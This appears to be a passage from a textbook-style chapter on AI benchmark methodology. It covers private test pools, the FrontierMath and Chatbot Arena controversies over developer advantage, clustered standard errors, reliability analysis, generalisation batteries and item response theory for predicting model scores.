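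Developers can exploit a test if its pool over-represents some tasks, such as multiple-choice questions in English. If the tester instead draws tasks in proportion to their importance, developers who learn the pattern will only train for what matters, so a high limit does not mean that they are exploiting the test.

The pencil template has 50,000 instances, but any one of them reveals the whole family to a developer that can generate look-alikes. For such a developer, *F* is closer to the number of families than the number of tasks.

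Drawing fewer tasks each time slows the leak but makes scores noisier. If a model's scores on different tasks have a standard deviation of 30 points, its average score has a standard deviation of 10 points on nine randomly drawn tasks and about 3 points on 100. But with 400 tasks in total, a tester who draws 100 per round passes the *F* ÷ 3 mark in the second round, while one who draws nine takes 15 rounds.

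Truong and colleagues propose that the tester keep changing the mixture of tasks it draws from, using reports of failures in real use and audits of what the test leaves out. The developer's old observations then go out of date. If a tenth of the mixture changes each round and the tester draws ten tasks at a time, the developer never has more than about 100 useful observations. New questions of the same kinds would not have this effect.

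### The MMLU-Pro simulation

To test these ideas, Truong and colleagues used the answers of 48 AI models to 13,542 questions from MMLU-Pro, a harder successor to MMLU. They fitted a statistical model with eight underlying skills and ran the game on a pool of 400 questions. The tester knew only 90 of the questions, which needed just four of the skills. The simulated developer had to divide a fixed budget among all eight.

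The result for society came close to the best possible when the tester drew questions at random, provided that the developer knew about all eight skills and had enough sample tasks, but stayed well below it when the test was published, however many questions the tester included. Over 200 rounds without corrections to the pool, regret kept growing, and it grew faster when the tester drew more questions per round. Regret rose at first and then fell when the pool was corrected.

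The simulation is a useful check on the algebra but weak evidence about real companies, because nobody trained a language model. Its fixed budget also means that improving one skill always harms another, whereas real training often improves several together. Most importantly, the argument holds only if developers believe that abilities outside the tester's pool might be tested. Truong and colleagues acknowledge that such beliefs are hard to measure.

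Their rule for how many tasks to draw is also only approximate. In one simulation it gave about 12 per round when 34 worked best, although many other numbers did almost as well. In another it gave about 10 when 3 worked best.

### Secret questions can be wrong

Outsiders cannot correct a benchmark's questions if those questions are withheld. This can be a serious problem, as it was for FrontierMath, Epoch AI's collection of very hard maths problems. In May 2026, Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Tiers 1-4* announced that an AI-assisted review had flagged fatal errors in about a third of the problems. A month later, Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Tier 4 (v2)* reported that Epoch had corrected 135 problems and removed 12, which together made up 42% of the benchmark. FrontierMath had launched 19 months earlier. Only 12 of the remaining 338 problems are public.

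A public benchmark lets anyone who doubts a question check it, but publishing the questions does not guarantee that someone will find the errors. SWE-bench Verified was public, and OpenAI still found many faulty tests in it long after its release.

In their paper on private benchmarks, Truong and colleagues recommend keeping the questions and answers secret but publishing what the test is meant to measure and the evidence that it does. The SAT works this way. Its owner publishes specifications and studies of how well scores predict university grades, and outside specialists review the test. This helps people judge whether a test covers the right abilities, but it would not have exposed the faulty FrontierMath problems, which only reviewers with access to the questions and answers could have found.

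### OpenAI's access to FrontierMath

A test can also be kept secret from everyone except one of the companies it ranks. OpenAI paid for most of FrontierMath, and in December 2024 it announced that its model o3 had scored 25.2%, when the previous best was 2.0%. According to a forum post cited in The Decoder's *OpenAI quietly funded independent math benchmark before setting record with o3*, the more than 60 mathematicians who helped write the problems did not know about OpenAI's role.

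*Clarifying the Creation and Use of the FrontierMath Benchmark* gives Epoch AI's account of its agreement with OpenAI. OpenAI commissioned and owns 300 problems, and receives the solutions to all but a holdout set of 50. Epoch may test any company's models and publish the results, but needs OpenAI's written permission to share the questions and answers with anyone else. It also needed permission to reveal OpenAI's involvement, and received it shortly before the o3 announcement. Epoch accepts that it should have been more open with the mathematicians, many of whom did not know who was paying.

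This account gives no reason to think that OpenAI trained o3 on the problems. However, a company can benefit from having the questions without training on them, for instance by using them to choose between versions of a model or to decide what kinds of mathematics to train it on. OpenAI's competitors did not have that chance, and OpenAI still has exclusive access to part of the benchmark.

The holdout set is a sensible safeguard, but Epoch was still finalising it when it published its account, so it could not have been used to check the original o3 score. It is also so small that it would reveal only a large unfair advantage. If a model can solve 25% of problems, and the 50 holdout problems are as hard as the other 250, chance alone could easily produce a difference of up to 13 points between its scores on the two sets. Since OpenAI has the holdout questions, it could also in principle pay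 mathematicians to solve them.

### Testing many versions and publishing the best

A developer can get a misleadingly high score on a secret test, without seeing any questions, by taking it many times and publishing only the best score. Suppose a test has 100 questions and a company enters 27 versions of a model, each of which can solve half of such questions. Their scores will vary by chance, with a standard deviation of 5 points. The best of 27 scores is on average about two standard deviations above the mean, so the company can expect to publish a score of about 60%.

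*The Leaderboard Illusion* (Singh, Nan and colleagues, 2025) reports that companies privately tested multiple model versions on Chatbot Arena, a website where people write a prompt, compare answers from two unnamed models and vote for the better one. The votes determine each model's rating. In early 2025, Meta tested 27 versions on the main leaderboard before releasing Llama 4, and Google tested 10. Companies did not have to publish the results for versions they chose not to release.

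To show how luck affects ratings, Singh and colleagues entered two identical copies of one of their own models. The copies received 1,069 and 1,052 points, and four other models ranked between them. Two different versions of a larger model received 1,097 and 1,059. In a simulation, testing more versions raised the best rating, but the paper puts the gain at about 100 points from ten versions in one place and about 50 from twenty in another.

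The website's operators, now called Arena, replied that these gains depended on how much variation the researchers built into the simulation. They estimate that luck adds only about 11 points after 50 versions and 3,000 votes, and that the advantage disappears as new votes come in. They also pointed out that the ratings of the two identical copies had overlapping margins of error and that any company could test several versions, and they argued that helping developers find their best model is good.

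Arena is right that fresh votes remove the luck, but Arena's users still like some versions more than others, and a company that tests 27 versions can choose the one they like best. Willison (2025) quotes a statement by Arena's operators that the Llama 4 version on the leaderboard was "a customized model to optimize for human preference". The rating was accurate for that version but a poor guide to the model that Meta released for general use.

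Companies also receive prompts from the site, which they can use for training. Singh and colleagues estimate that OpenAI and Google each received about a fifth of the data, while 83 open-weight models together received 30%. When the researchers increased the share of Arena data in a model's training mixture from zero to 70%, the model's win rate on ArenaHard, a fixed test built from Arena prompts, rose from 23.5% to 49.9%. The model gained little on other tasks. Arena objects that ArenaHard has only 500 prompts and uses a model as the judge, so the result does not show how much the training would raise a rating from human votes. The result is still good evidence that a constant supply of new prompts doesn't prevent family-specific training.

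Both sides have an interest in the outcome. Many of the paper's authors worked at Cohere, which enters models on the leaderboard, and Arena was defending its own product.

Singh and colleagues wanted Arena to publish every result and to limit each company to, for example, three versions at a time. The policy LMArena adopted in May 2025 does neither. If a company tested more than ten versions at once, the released model's rating is marked as provisional until the model has collected 2,000 new votes. The new votes correct for a version that scored well by luck, but not for one chosen to please the voters. The equivalent for an ordinary secret test would be to retest the winning version on new questions, preferably from new families.

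### Why private tests saturate too

If secrecy keeps a test useful for longer, private benchmarks should saturate more slowly than public ones. Akhtar, Reuel and colleagues (2026), in *When AI Benchmarks Plateau*, found no significant difference. They studied 60 text benchmarks and classed 29 as highly saturated. Their index compares the gap between the best and fifth-best models with the uncertainty in that gap:

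saturation = exp(−(gap ÷ standard error)²).

The index is 1 if the top five models score the same and falls towards 0 as their scores separate. Because some benchmarks are very large, the researchers calculate the standard error as if each test had only the square root of its real number of questions. On a test with 10,000 questions where the best model scores 90% and the fifth 86%, this gives an index of 0.47, or moderate saturation. With the real number of questions, the index would be practically zero. Using the square root changes the order of the benchmarks only slightly, but it moved more than 80% of them into a different saturation category.

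The simplest explanation for the lack of a difference is that only four of the 60 benchmarks were private. Even if private tests were half as likely to saturate as public ones, there would be about a one-in-four chance of finding two or more of the four saturated, so the study does not show that secrecy has no effect.

Akhtar and colleagues suggest that secrecy stops helping once developers know what kind of questions a test contains. This fits the evidence on family-specific training and would apply to any private set that resembles public examples. A more welcome possibility is that the leading models have all learned the skill, in which case they should do equally well on secret questions. The index measures only how close the top scores are, so we can't use it to tell which explanation is right.

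For the same reason, the index is a poor way to judge whether secrecy keeps scores accurate. A company that trained on a public test's answers might score far above its competitors, which would make the test look less saturated. If five models all score 95% on a private test, it may no longer separate them, but each score could still accurately measure what the model can do.

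## How many families and how many tasks in each

A tester with money for 500 tasks could take 25 from each of 20 families or five from each of 100. The second option gives much more information. Tasks in a family are variants of one another, so a system that fails one tends to fail the others because of the same gap in its skills. Another variant therefore adds less information than a task from a new family.

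### Why 500 tasks can be worth 47

The correlation *ρ* measures how strongly a system's results on tasks in the same family are related. When *ρ* is 0, the result on one task doesn't help predict the result on another, and when it is 1, the system passes or fails the whole family. Suppose a system can solve 60% of all tasks of the kinds a test covers, and *ρ* is 0.4. Its chance of solving a task is then 76% if it solved another task in the same family, and 36% if it failed that other task.

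Correlated results make the average score less certain, because a few unlucky families can move it a long way. With *m* tasks in each family, the variance of the average is larger than it would be for independent tasks by a factor that statisticians call the design effect:

design effect = 1 + (*m* − 1)*ρ*.

Dividing the number of tasks by the design effect gives the number of independent tasks that would be equally informative. For 25 tasks per family, the design effect is 1 + 24 × 0.4 = 10.6, so 500 tasks are as informative as about 47 independent ones.

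| Design | Design effect | Equivalent independent tasks | Standard error |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20 families of 25 | 10.6 | 47 | 7.1 points |
| 100 families of 5 | 2.6 | 192 | 3.5 points |
| 500 families of 1 | 1 | 500 | 2.2 points |

A tester who treated all 500 tasks as independent would report a standard error of 2.2 points for every design. With 20 families, their 95% confidence interval would extend only 4 points either side of the score, when it should extend 14.

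Writing more tasks for the same families soon stops helping. However many tasks it has, the test is equivalent to at most the number of families divided by *ρ*, which is 50 independent tasks for the 20 families here. Even weak correlations matter when families are large. *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove* (2026) applies the formula to safety tests that use templates and paraphrases. With 25 prompts per family and a *ρ* of 0.1, such a test is equivalent to one with 29% as many independent prompts.

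A designer should therefore prefer many families with a few tasks in each. The main obstacle is cost, since a new family needs a new idea, while a new instance may need only new numbers. Zhou, Wen and colleagues (2026), in *How Much Can Repeated Running Buy?*, give a formula for dividing a budget between coding problems and repeated runs of each problem. The same algebra works for families and tasks:

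best *m* = √((1 − *ρ*) ÷ *ρ* × cost of a new family ÷ cost of one more task).

If *ρ* is 0.4 and a new family costs 24 times as much as another task, six tasks per family is best. If it costs only six times as much, three is best. At least two are worth having in any case, because the tester cannot estimate *ρ* with only one task per family.

### Estimating the error from the results

Testers seldom know *ρ* before a test, but they can allow for it afterwards. Miller (2024), in *Adding Error Bars to Evals*, recommends clustered standard errors, a method from the social sciences. Write *n* for the number of tasks, *sᵢ* for the score on task *i*, and *s̄* for the average. Then

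clustered error² = ordinary error² + (1 ÷ *n*²) × the sum of (*sᵢ* − *s̄*)(*sⱼ* − *s̄*),

where the sum covers every pair of different tasks in the same family, counted once in each order. A pair raises the error if both scores are above average or both are below, and lowers it if they are on opposite sides.

For example, suppose a system passes both tasks in one family and fails both in another. The average is 0.5, and every score is 0.5 away from it. Without a small-sample correction, the ordinary squared standard error is 0.25 ÷ 4 = 0.0625. The four ordered pairs of tasks in the same family add another 4 × 0.25 ÷ 16 = 0.0625. The total is 0.125, the same as for two independent tasks, because each family behaved like a single task.

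Miller calculated both kinds of error for Anthropic models on three benchmarks. Two of them contain several questions about each passage of text, and the third, MGSM, has the same maths problems in ten languages. The last column follows from the ratio of the two errors.

| Benchmark | Questions | Groups | Ordinary error | Clustered error | Equivalent independent questions |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
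| DROP | 9,622 | 588 | 0.44 | 1.34 | about 1,000 |
| MGSM | 2,500 | 250 | 0.86 | 1.62 | about 700 |
| RACE-H | 3,498 | 1,045 | 0.46 | 0.51 | about 2,900 |

Linked questions reduce the effective size of DROP by nearly nine-tenths but that of RACE-H by less than a fifth, so the reduction varies too much to guess in advance.

The loss can be even greater with generated variants. *ASyMOB* (Shalyt, Elimelech and Kaminer, 2025) made 35,368 university mathematics problems from 100 originals by changing their numbers and symbols. Treating the variants as independent gave 95% intervals of about ±0.5 points. Clustering them by original problem gave about ±2.4 points, equivalent to a test of 1,440 independent questions. Even the wider interval may be too narrow for some purposes, because the paper first adjusted for how hard each question was for other models. That adjustment makes sense for comparing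 models on these 100 problems, but a score on 100 different originals would also depend on how hard those happened to be.

To compare two models, Miller advises testers to take the difference between their scores on each question, because the same questions are usually hard for both and the shared difficulty cancels out. With plausible figures, detecting a true gap of 3 points four times out of five takes about 970 independent questions. If the questions come in families of five and the differences within a family have a correlation of 0.4, it takes about 2,500.

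*Resolution Diagnostics for Paired LLM Evaluation* (2026) compared neighbouring models in the MMLU-Pro top ten. Treating the benchmark's 14 subjects as families raised the number of pairs too close to separate from four to six out of nine. The number of questions needed to separate the fourth- and fifth-placed models rose from 432 to 13,621, more than the benchmark contains. The correlation within subjects is only about 0.04, but it has a large effect because each subject has about 859 questions.

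That correction treats the 14 subjects as a sample from a wider range of knowledge, so it is appropriate for claims about that wider range. For a claim about those 14 subjects alone, the choice of subjects adds no uncertainty, because all of them were tested. *New Report*, from the US standards institute NIST, makes a similar distinction between "benchmark accuracy", on the questions in the test, and "generalized accuracy", on the wider set of questions like them. Two models can differ significantly in benchmark accuracy but not in generalized accuracy.

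### Splitting the variation into parts

Scores also vary from run to run, and different systems do better on different families. The tester can use generalisability theory, which the psychologist Lee Cronbach and colleagues set out in a 1972 book, to estimate how much of the variation comes from each source, and then spend money on reducing the largest.

| Source of variation | Example | How to reduce its effect on a ranking |
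|---|---|---|
| System | One system is better overall | This is what the test is trying to measure |
| Family | Every system finds invoices harder than train journeys | Give all systems the same families |
| System and family together | One system is unusually good at invoices | Add families |
| System and instance together | One system fails on a particular invoice | Add instances or families |
| Repeated run | A system passes a task once and fails it the next time | Add runs, instances or families |

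Write *S* for the variance between systems and *A*, *B* and *C* for the last three rows. With *f* families, *m* instances in each and *r* runs of each instance, the reliability of a ranking is

*S* ÷ (*S* + *A*/*f* + *B*/(*fm*) + *C*/(*fmr*)).

A reliability of 1 means that differences in average scores reflect only lasting differences between systems. Suppose a pilot study gives *S* = 100, *A* = 600, *B* = 600 and *C* = 800, in squared percentage points, and the current test has 20 families of five tasks, with each task run once. The tester can double the number of attempts.

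| Design | Attempts per system | Error variance | Reliability |
|---|---|---|---|
| Current test | 100 | 30 + 6 + 8 = 44 | 0.69 |
| Run every task twice | 200 | 30 + 6 + 4 = 40 | 0.71 |
| Double the instances | 200 | 30 + 3 + 4 = 37 | 0.73 |
| Double the families | 200 | 15 + 3 + 4 = 22 | 0.82 |

Only new families reduce the largest term. Even with unlimited instances and runs, the original 20 families could not raise the reliability above 0.77.

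The pilot has to run each task more than once. *Reliability*, from the same Stanford AIMS Lab textbook as *Validity*, explains that with one run per task, a tester can't tell whether a system is bad at the task or was unlucky. *Ask Which, Not How Good* (2026) uses three runs for this reason.

The best way to make a score more precise can differ between two tests with the same average. NIST describes two sets of tasks, and a group of models averaged about 83% on each. One set asks about small tables of data, and the other asks whether arguments are logically valid. Compared with the logic set, the models' results on the table set varied less between runs of the same question but more between questions. Extra runs would therefore help more with the logic set, and extra questions would help more with the table set.

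### What limits current tests

*Agent Evaluation Reliability* (Hardy, Azam and colleagues, 2026) estimated these sources of variation for 22 benchmarks of AI agents. Its main analysis covers nine benchmarks, 54 models and 13 harnesses. Reliability was between 0.94 and 0.99 for rankings of complete systems, each a model with its harness, but ranged from 0.15 to 0.84 for rankings of the models alone, because a model that does well with one harness may do worse with another.

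Hardy and colleagues calculate that even unlimited extra tasks of the same kinds would raise the reliability of the model rankings by at most 0.10. On Online-Mind2Web, which tests how well models use websites and already has 300 tasks, reliability would rise from 0.148 to 0.153. The gain is limited because extra tasks cannot average out the effect of a harness. These estimates are rough, since each benchmark used only two or three harnesses.

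Spreading the tasks over different benchmarks helps much more. For a ranking across varied agent work, the projected reliability is 0.44 with all the tasks from one benchmark and 0.75 with the same number spread over nine. By the formula, the error falls to about a quarter rather than a ninth, because using more benchmarks does not reduce the error that comes from the harness or from the total number of tasks. Hardy and colleagues also estimate that about 14 tasks from each benchmark would give a reliability of 0.71 for $8,144, while the full set costs more than $47,000. These figures are based on the assumptions that the benchmarks are similarly informative and that adding one costs nothing to set up, which favours using more benchmarks.

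Repeated runs can also add little information. Zhou and colleagues gave 16 models 99 recent programming problems and ran each problem five times with each of two prompts. On average, a model got the same result on all five runs for about 80% of the problems. The median correlation between runs of the same problem was 0.74, so a model's 495 runs with one prompt gave only about as much information as 125 independent runs. Unlimited repeats would have narrowed the median model's confidence interval by 14%. With intervals that accounted for the correlation, 12 of the 15 adjacent pairs on the leaderboard were too close to separate.

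The models ran at a setting that makes their answers fairly predictable, and many of the problems were either easy or very hard for them. Repeating a task should help more when a system passes it about half the time. *ReasonBENCH* (2025) attributes only about 1% of the variation in its scores to repeats, but that figure seems to cover only differences between whole runs. Luck on individual questions probably accounts for part of the quarter of the variation that the paper leaves unexplained.

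### Average, worst-case and all-correct scores

A tester can combine several results from one family in different ways. The average estimates how often the system will succeed on a new instance. The lowest score shows how badly the system can do when the details are unfavourable. The all-correct score shows whether the system can complete a whole set without a mistake, as the joint pass rate does for different questions about one rule.

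Like success on a long chain, the all-correct score falls as the tester adds instances, even if the system's ability stays the same. The worst-case score falls too. Suppose a system has a 90% chance of success on every attempt at every instance, so all instances are equally hard. For the worst-case score, the system attempts each instance ten times, and the tester takes the lowest success rate. For the all-correct score, the system attempts each instance once.

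| Instances | Average | Expected worst-case score | Chance of all correct |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 90% | 90% | 90% |
| 5 | 90% | 78% | 59% |
| 10 | 90% | 74% | 35% |
| 25 | 90% | 68% | 7% |
| 50 | 90% | 65% | 0.5% |

A worst-case score of 65% from 50 instances is thus no evidence that the system has a weak spot. To check for one, the tester should rerun the worst instance. If the low score was due to chance, the success rate will return to about 90%.

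All-correct scores are comparable only for sets of the same size. If families differ in size, the tester can calculate how often a random set of, say, five instances from each family would be all correct. If a system gets eight of a family's ten instances right, 56 of the 252 possible sets of five are all correct, or 22%.

The all-correct score is still useful because it shows how failures are distributed. Suppose two systems both average 90% on ten families of ten tasks. One makes mistakes at random across all the families, while the other solves nine families perfectly and fails every task in the tenth. The first gets all ten tasks right in about 35% of families and the second in 90%. A buyer could use the second system safely by not giving it the tenth kind of work.

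An overall average also depends on how the tester weights families of different sizes, which is why METR uses its square-root weights.

### The Harmony study

Uzunoğlu, Li and Khashabi (2025), in *The Flaw of Averages*, propose a measure called Harmony to show when a benchmark's average hides uneven results. They sort the questions into groups that a model treats similarly, then calculate its accuracy in each. For a group with a share *w* of the questions and accuracy *a*, the formula computes

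*w* × exp(−((*a* − *μ*) ÷ *b*)²),

where *μ* is the overall accuracy and *b* depends on how much accuracy typically varies between groups. Dividing each result by their total gives shares *p* that add up to 1. With *k* groups,

Harmony = −(sum of *p* log *p*) ÷ log *k*.

It is 1 when the shares are equal and approaches 0 when one group has nearly everything.

The researchers measured Harmony on 19 multiple-choice benchmarks using 36 models. They found, for instance, that biology questions dominate ARC-Easy, a school science test, so a model good at biology can score well despite weaknesses in physics or geography. When they removed questions that closely resembled others, accuracy stayed about the same on benchmarks with high Harmony and changed significantly on those with low Harmony. However, they removed a larger share of questions from the low-Harmony benchmarks, up to half compared with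 as little as 5% from the high-Harmony ones, which could explain part of the difference.

The formula also has a serious weakness because it can miss the unevenness it is meant to detect. Uzunoğlu and colleagues give the example of a model that scores 90% in microbiology and 50% in plant biology, where the average describes neither. If the two groups are the same size, both scores are 20 points from the average, so the groups get equal shares and Harmony is a perfect 1. If the model instead scores 70% in both, but four-fifths of the questions are about microbiology, Harmony falls to 0.72.

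The advice to look at the results that make up the average is still sound. A table of each family's score, number of tasks and margin of error would show those results better than another summary number.

### Publishing results item by item

Calculating a clustered standard error, a paired comparison or an all-correct score requires the results on individual items, not just a single published percentage. Jiang, Zhang and colleagues (2026) argue in *Position* that a science of AI evaluation needs every model's result on every item, along with the items and the models' responses. They have started OpenEval, a public collection of such data.

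Makers of educational tests routinely try out questions and examine the results before using them. Results for individual questions can reveal faults that a total score doesn't show. A question that strong candidates fail more often than weak ones may have a wrong answer key, and one that suddenly becomes easier may have leaked.

A tester can keep the questions secret by publishing only whether each system passed or failed each task, with a code for each task and family. Outsiders could then calculate every error and score described here, though they could not check whether a suspicious question is faulty. A developer that has kept logs of the test might still match the codes to its own model's answers and learn which ones were right. To avoid this, the tester could wait until it retires the tasks, then publish the item results and questions together.

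## What a battery must show to support a claim of generalisation

To support a claim that a system generalises, a tester needs to group its scores by how much the tasks differ from anything it has practised, and report a separate score for each group. An overall average cannot support the claim because it hides the differences between these groups.

| Distance | Example for a system that practised published sums | What a fall from the row above may mean |
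|---|---|---|
| Familiar instances | The published sums | – |
| New instances | Other two-digit sums | The system memorised answers |
| Held-out families | Sums in base eight | Its methods work only for the practised families |
| New domains | Planning a delivery route | Its methods work only for arithmetic |

To support a claim of generalisation, scores should start well above chance and fall only a little from one row to the next, and people should find the tasks in every row equally hard. Following Chollet's distinction, tasks in the lower rows should also be new to the developer, not just to the system.

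### Two systems that average 70%

Suppose two systems trained on bookkeeping take a battery with equal numbers of tasks at three distances from that training, and people find all the tasks equally hard.

| | New instances of practised families | Held-out bookkeeping families | New domain | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| System A | 95% | 70% | 45% | 70% |
| System B | 72% | 70% | 68% | 70% |

A firm that needs only the practised kinds of bookkeeping should buy System A, which makes 5 mistakes in 100 of those tasks, compared with 28 for System B. A firm that cannot predict what it will need next year has more reason to buy System B. The two systems score equally on held-out families, but System A scores 23 points higher on practised work and 23 points lower in the new domain. For a firm with a mixture of work, System A is therefore the better choice if the firm has more practised work than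 work from new domains.

There is good evidence of generalisation beyond bookkeeping only for System B. Even so, System B fails about a third of the tasks in the new domain, so its work there still needs checking.

A small fall in score is not enough by itself to show generalisation, because a program that guesses among four answers scores about 25% at every distance. System B's scores would also be level if its developer had trained it on the "new" domain. To rule this out, the tester could write those tasks after the developer has finished the model.

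The tester also needs enough families to show that the fall is small. With 100 families of five tasks at each distance, each score might have a standard error of about 3.5 points, as in the earlier example. The difference between two scores then has a standard error of about 5 points, so System B's 4-point fall is compatible with anything from a 6-point rise to a 14-point fall. The lack of a statistically significant fall doesn't show that System B generalises, because a fall is rarely significant in a small test. It is better to decide beforehand how large a fall would be acceptable, then check that the whole margin of error stays below that limit.

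### When the new tasks are simply harder

If people scored 90% on the practised families and 60% in the new domain, difficulty alone could explain 30 of the 50 points that System A lost. A drop in raw score therefore does not prove that a developer gamed the test. Three controls help to separate difficulty from lack of practice.

**Human baselines.** The tester gives all the tasks to people who have not prepared for them and keeps sets of tasks on which they score about the same. This is safer than subtracting the drop in human scores from the model's drop afterwards, because a 10-point drop from 99% does not mean the same as one from 60%. However, the matched sets may still differ in difficulty for a model, because people and models find different things hard. For example, a program can easily copy a long string of digits backwards, which people find tedious.

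An older model that finished training before either set of tasks was published has not trained on either. If it scores equally well on both sets, while a newer model scores much higher on the published set than on the other, training on the published tasks is the more likely explanation. This comparison doesn't work if the older model scores close to zero on both sets.

An equal-practice control checks whether System A scores lower on the held-out families because it has had less practice on them. The tester trains copies of the system on the same number of examples from each family, old and new. If the score on the held-out families then rises from 70% to 94%, lack of practice explains the lower score. If it rises only to 75%, those families are probably harder for the system to learn. The tester should run this control last, because the families are no longer held out afterwards.

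The puzzle experiment by Tam and colleagues shows how much the choice of control matters. ReTool scored 29 points lower on the withheld puzzle families than on the practised ones. The untrained model did about equally well on both when it reasoned step by step, but the researchers also tried four methods in which it wrote functions to solve the puzzles.

| Method, without extra training | Practised families | Withheld families | Change |
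|---|---|---|---|
| Step-by-step reasoning | 58.0% | 55.7% | −2.3 |
| LATM | 77.6% | 58.3% | −19.3 |
| CRAFT | 74.1% | 76.5% | +2.4 |
| TroVE | 52.6% | 55.9% | +3.3 |
| KTCE | 61.0% | 65.1% | +4.1 |

None of these methods involved practice on either group, yet LATM's score fell by 19 points. The withheld puzzles were evidently harder for some methods than for others. Practice accounts for 10 to 33 points of the difference between ReTool's two scores, depending on which row serves as the control. ReTool also runs code, so plain step-by-step reasoning is not obviously the fairest control.

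Tam and colleagues also tested SMITH in a new domain, questions about photographs, where it scored 42.6%. That is 37 points below its score on the withheld puzzles, but nobody matched the two tests for difficulty, so SMITH's lead over the best method without extra training is more informative. That lead was 7.6 points on practised puzzles, 3.4 on withheld ones and 7.6 on the photograph questions, so the training still helped on tasks unlike those SMITH had practised.

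Even a fall that remains after all three controls does not show that a developer set out to raise the score. Ordinary web text contains far more sums in base ten than in base eight, and a model trained on it will be better at base ten. Establishing intent would require evidence about how the developer chose the training data.

### What most benchmarks leave out

Few published benchmarks include these comparisons. Bean and colleagues reviewed the construct validity of 445 benchmarks from leading conferences between 2018 and 2024. A keyword search narrowed 46,114 papers to 2,189, which a language model and then 29 experts screened to select the 445.

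| What the benchmark's makers did | Share of the 445 |
|---|---|
| Defined what the benchmark measures | 78.2% |
| Compared it with other benchmarks for similar abilities | 35.2% |
| Compared models with people | 32.4% |
| Compared the results with a more realistic setting | 31.2% |
| Used statistical tests or margins of error to compare results | 16.0% |
| Used complete real-world tasks | under 10% |

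About two-thirds of the benchmarks lack the human results that a tester needs to match difficulty. Where benchmark makers defined what they were measuring, 47.8% of the definitions were of concepts whose meaning people dispute, such as "harmlessness".

Bean and colleagues make eight recommendations:

1. Define the ability, including what the benchmark leaves out.
2. Measure only that ability, and check separately for other demands such as a strict answer format.
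3. Choose tasks that represent the whole range the benchmark is about.
4. Report the weaknesses of any older dataset that the benchmark reuses.
5. Test for contamination and keep some items back.
6. Report margins of error and compare models with statistical tests.
7. Study the errors, to see whether models fail for lack of the ability or for some other reason.
8. Explain why the benchmark is a valid measure of the ability.

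The checklist reveals some avoidable faults in GSM8K. Its makers knew that arithmetic slips could lower a score meant to measure reasoning, and they gave their own model a calculator. But they did not build one into the benchmark, so later scores depend partly on the tester's set-up. They also published no analysis of the errors.

The percentages are approximate because most papers were judged by only one expert. On the 46 papers that two experts read, their agreement averaged 0.52, where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect. The review leaves out benchmarks that companies released without a conference paper.

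For a claim of generalisation, the fifth recommendation does not go far enough, because the designer also needs to hold back whole families.

### Prediction as a test of the battery

If a battery's scores reflect abilities that matter elsewhere, they should predict how well systems do on tasks outside the battery. Psychologists call this predictive validity. Krumdick, Wiemerslage and colleagues (2026) tested it in *Cost-Efficient Estimation of General Abilities Across Benchmarks*. They gave 109,564 items from 163 tasks to 65 models and published the answers as a dataset called WILD. From a model's answers to only 16 items, their method predicted its scores on 112 other tasks with an average error of less than 7 percentage points.

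The method uses item response theory, which educational testers developed to compare pupils who had taken different exams. It estimates the ability of each test-taker and the difficulty of each item from the same table of right and wrong answers. In a common form,

chance of a correct answer = 1 ÷ (1 + e^(−*α*(*θ* − *δ*))).

Here *θ* is the test-taker's ability, *δ* is the item's difficulty, and *α* is how sharply the item separates strong test-takers from weak ones. If ability equals difficulty, the chance of a correct answer is 50%. If ability is one unit higher than difficulty, the chance is 73% when *α* is 1 and 88% when *α* is 2.

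A single ability cannot describe one model that is better at history and another that is better at algebra. Krumdick and colleagues therefore replace *θ* with a general ability *g*, which counts on every item, plus a few others that count more on some items than on others:

*θ* = *g* + *w*₁*a*₁ + *w*₂*a*₂ + …

Each model has its own abilities *a*, and each item has its own weights *w*. Suppose two models both have a *g* of 1, but *a*₁ is 0.8 for one and −0.8 for the other. On an item with a difficulty of 1, an *α* of 1 and no weight on the extra abilities, each model has a 50% chance of answering correctly. If the item instead gives *a*₁ a weight of 1, their chances are 69% and 31%. A program finds the values that best fit the answers, and nobody decides in advance what *a*₁ stands for.

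The experiment had four steps, which the researchers repeated with 20 random divisions of the models:

1. Fit the formula to the answers of 55 models on all the tasks.
2. Give each of the other ten models one item at a time from some of the tasks, and update the estimate of its abilities after each answer.
3. Use the estimate to predict its scores on tasks from which it has answered nothing.
4. Compare the predictions with its real scores.

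In the second step, the program chooses items adaptively, so each model gets different ones. An item is most informative when the result is hard to guess. With a single ability, an item provides *α*²*p*(1 − *p*) of information, where *p* is the chance of a correct answer. When *α* is 1, this is 0.25 if *p* is 50% but only about 0.05 if *p* is 95%. With several abilities, the program picks the item that should most reduce the uncertainty in its predictions.

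The average error fell below 6 points after 128 items. When the program also considered how many tokens (the pieces of text that models process) each item used, it needed 22,000 tokens instead of 141,000 to reduce the error to 7 points. For a fixed number of items, predictions tended to improve when the items came from more tasks, which further supports spreading a test over many families.

The result is impressive, but the 112 tasks were not entirely new, because the other 55 models had already answered them. Their answers showed how hard each task was and which abilities it required. The program could not have made such predictions for a task that no model had attempted. An average error of 7 points is also too large to rank models with similar scores. The main analysis left out reasoning models, although a preliminary check suggested that the method works for them too.

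A battery's ability to predict scores on other benchmarks is weak evidence of how models will do on work outside benchmarks. All the tasks in WILD come from 27 existing benchmarks, and a program can mark the answers. If developers train models for this kind of benchmark in general, scores on some will predict scores on others whether or not the models can do anything else. The top-scoring models on Epoch AI's benchmark index, for instance, fell short in Epoch's trial of real work.

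A tougher test would be to use the battery to predict models' results in a workplace before they start there, then compare the error with that of a simple guess. Suppose models complete 60% of a company's tasks on average, and predicting 60% for every model gives an average error of 12 points. A battery whose predictions are off by an average of 4 points has measured something that matters at that company, but one that is off by 11 is almost useless to it.

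### Why benchmark scores rise together

A few items can predict so much because models that do well on one benchmark usually do well on others. Epoch AI found a median rank correlation of 0.73 between pairs of benchmarks. The median was 0.79 for benchmarks in the same category, such as mathematics or coding, and 0.68 for those in different categories.

Epoch uses this agreement to combine dozens of benchmarks into its Capabilities Index. The index uses the formula above with a single ability, on a scale that puts Claude 3.5 Sonnet at 130 and GPT-5 at 150 (Epoch AI, *Methodology*). Barry and Lee (2026), in *GPT-6 Astra leads on math benchmarks, but not on software engineering*, put GPT-6 Astra at 166 overall in September, with 170 for mathematics and 164 for software engineering. Claude Fable 5.1 scored 164 overall but 167 for software engineering. Mantell and Stewart reported that Claude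 Opus 5.5 had joined GPT-6 Astra at the top by late October.

A six-point difference on this scale can be substantial. If a model at 164 is expected to score 50%, a model at 170 should score 62% on a benchmark that separates models as gradually as WeirdML, a test of unusual machine-learning tasks, and 78% on one that separates them as sharply as ARC-AGI.

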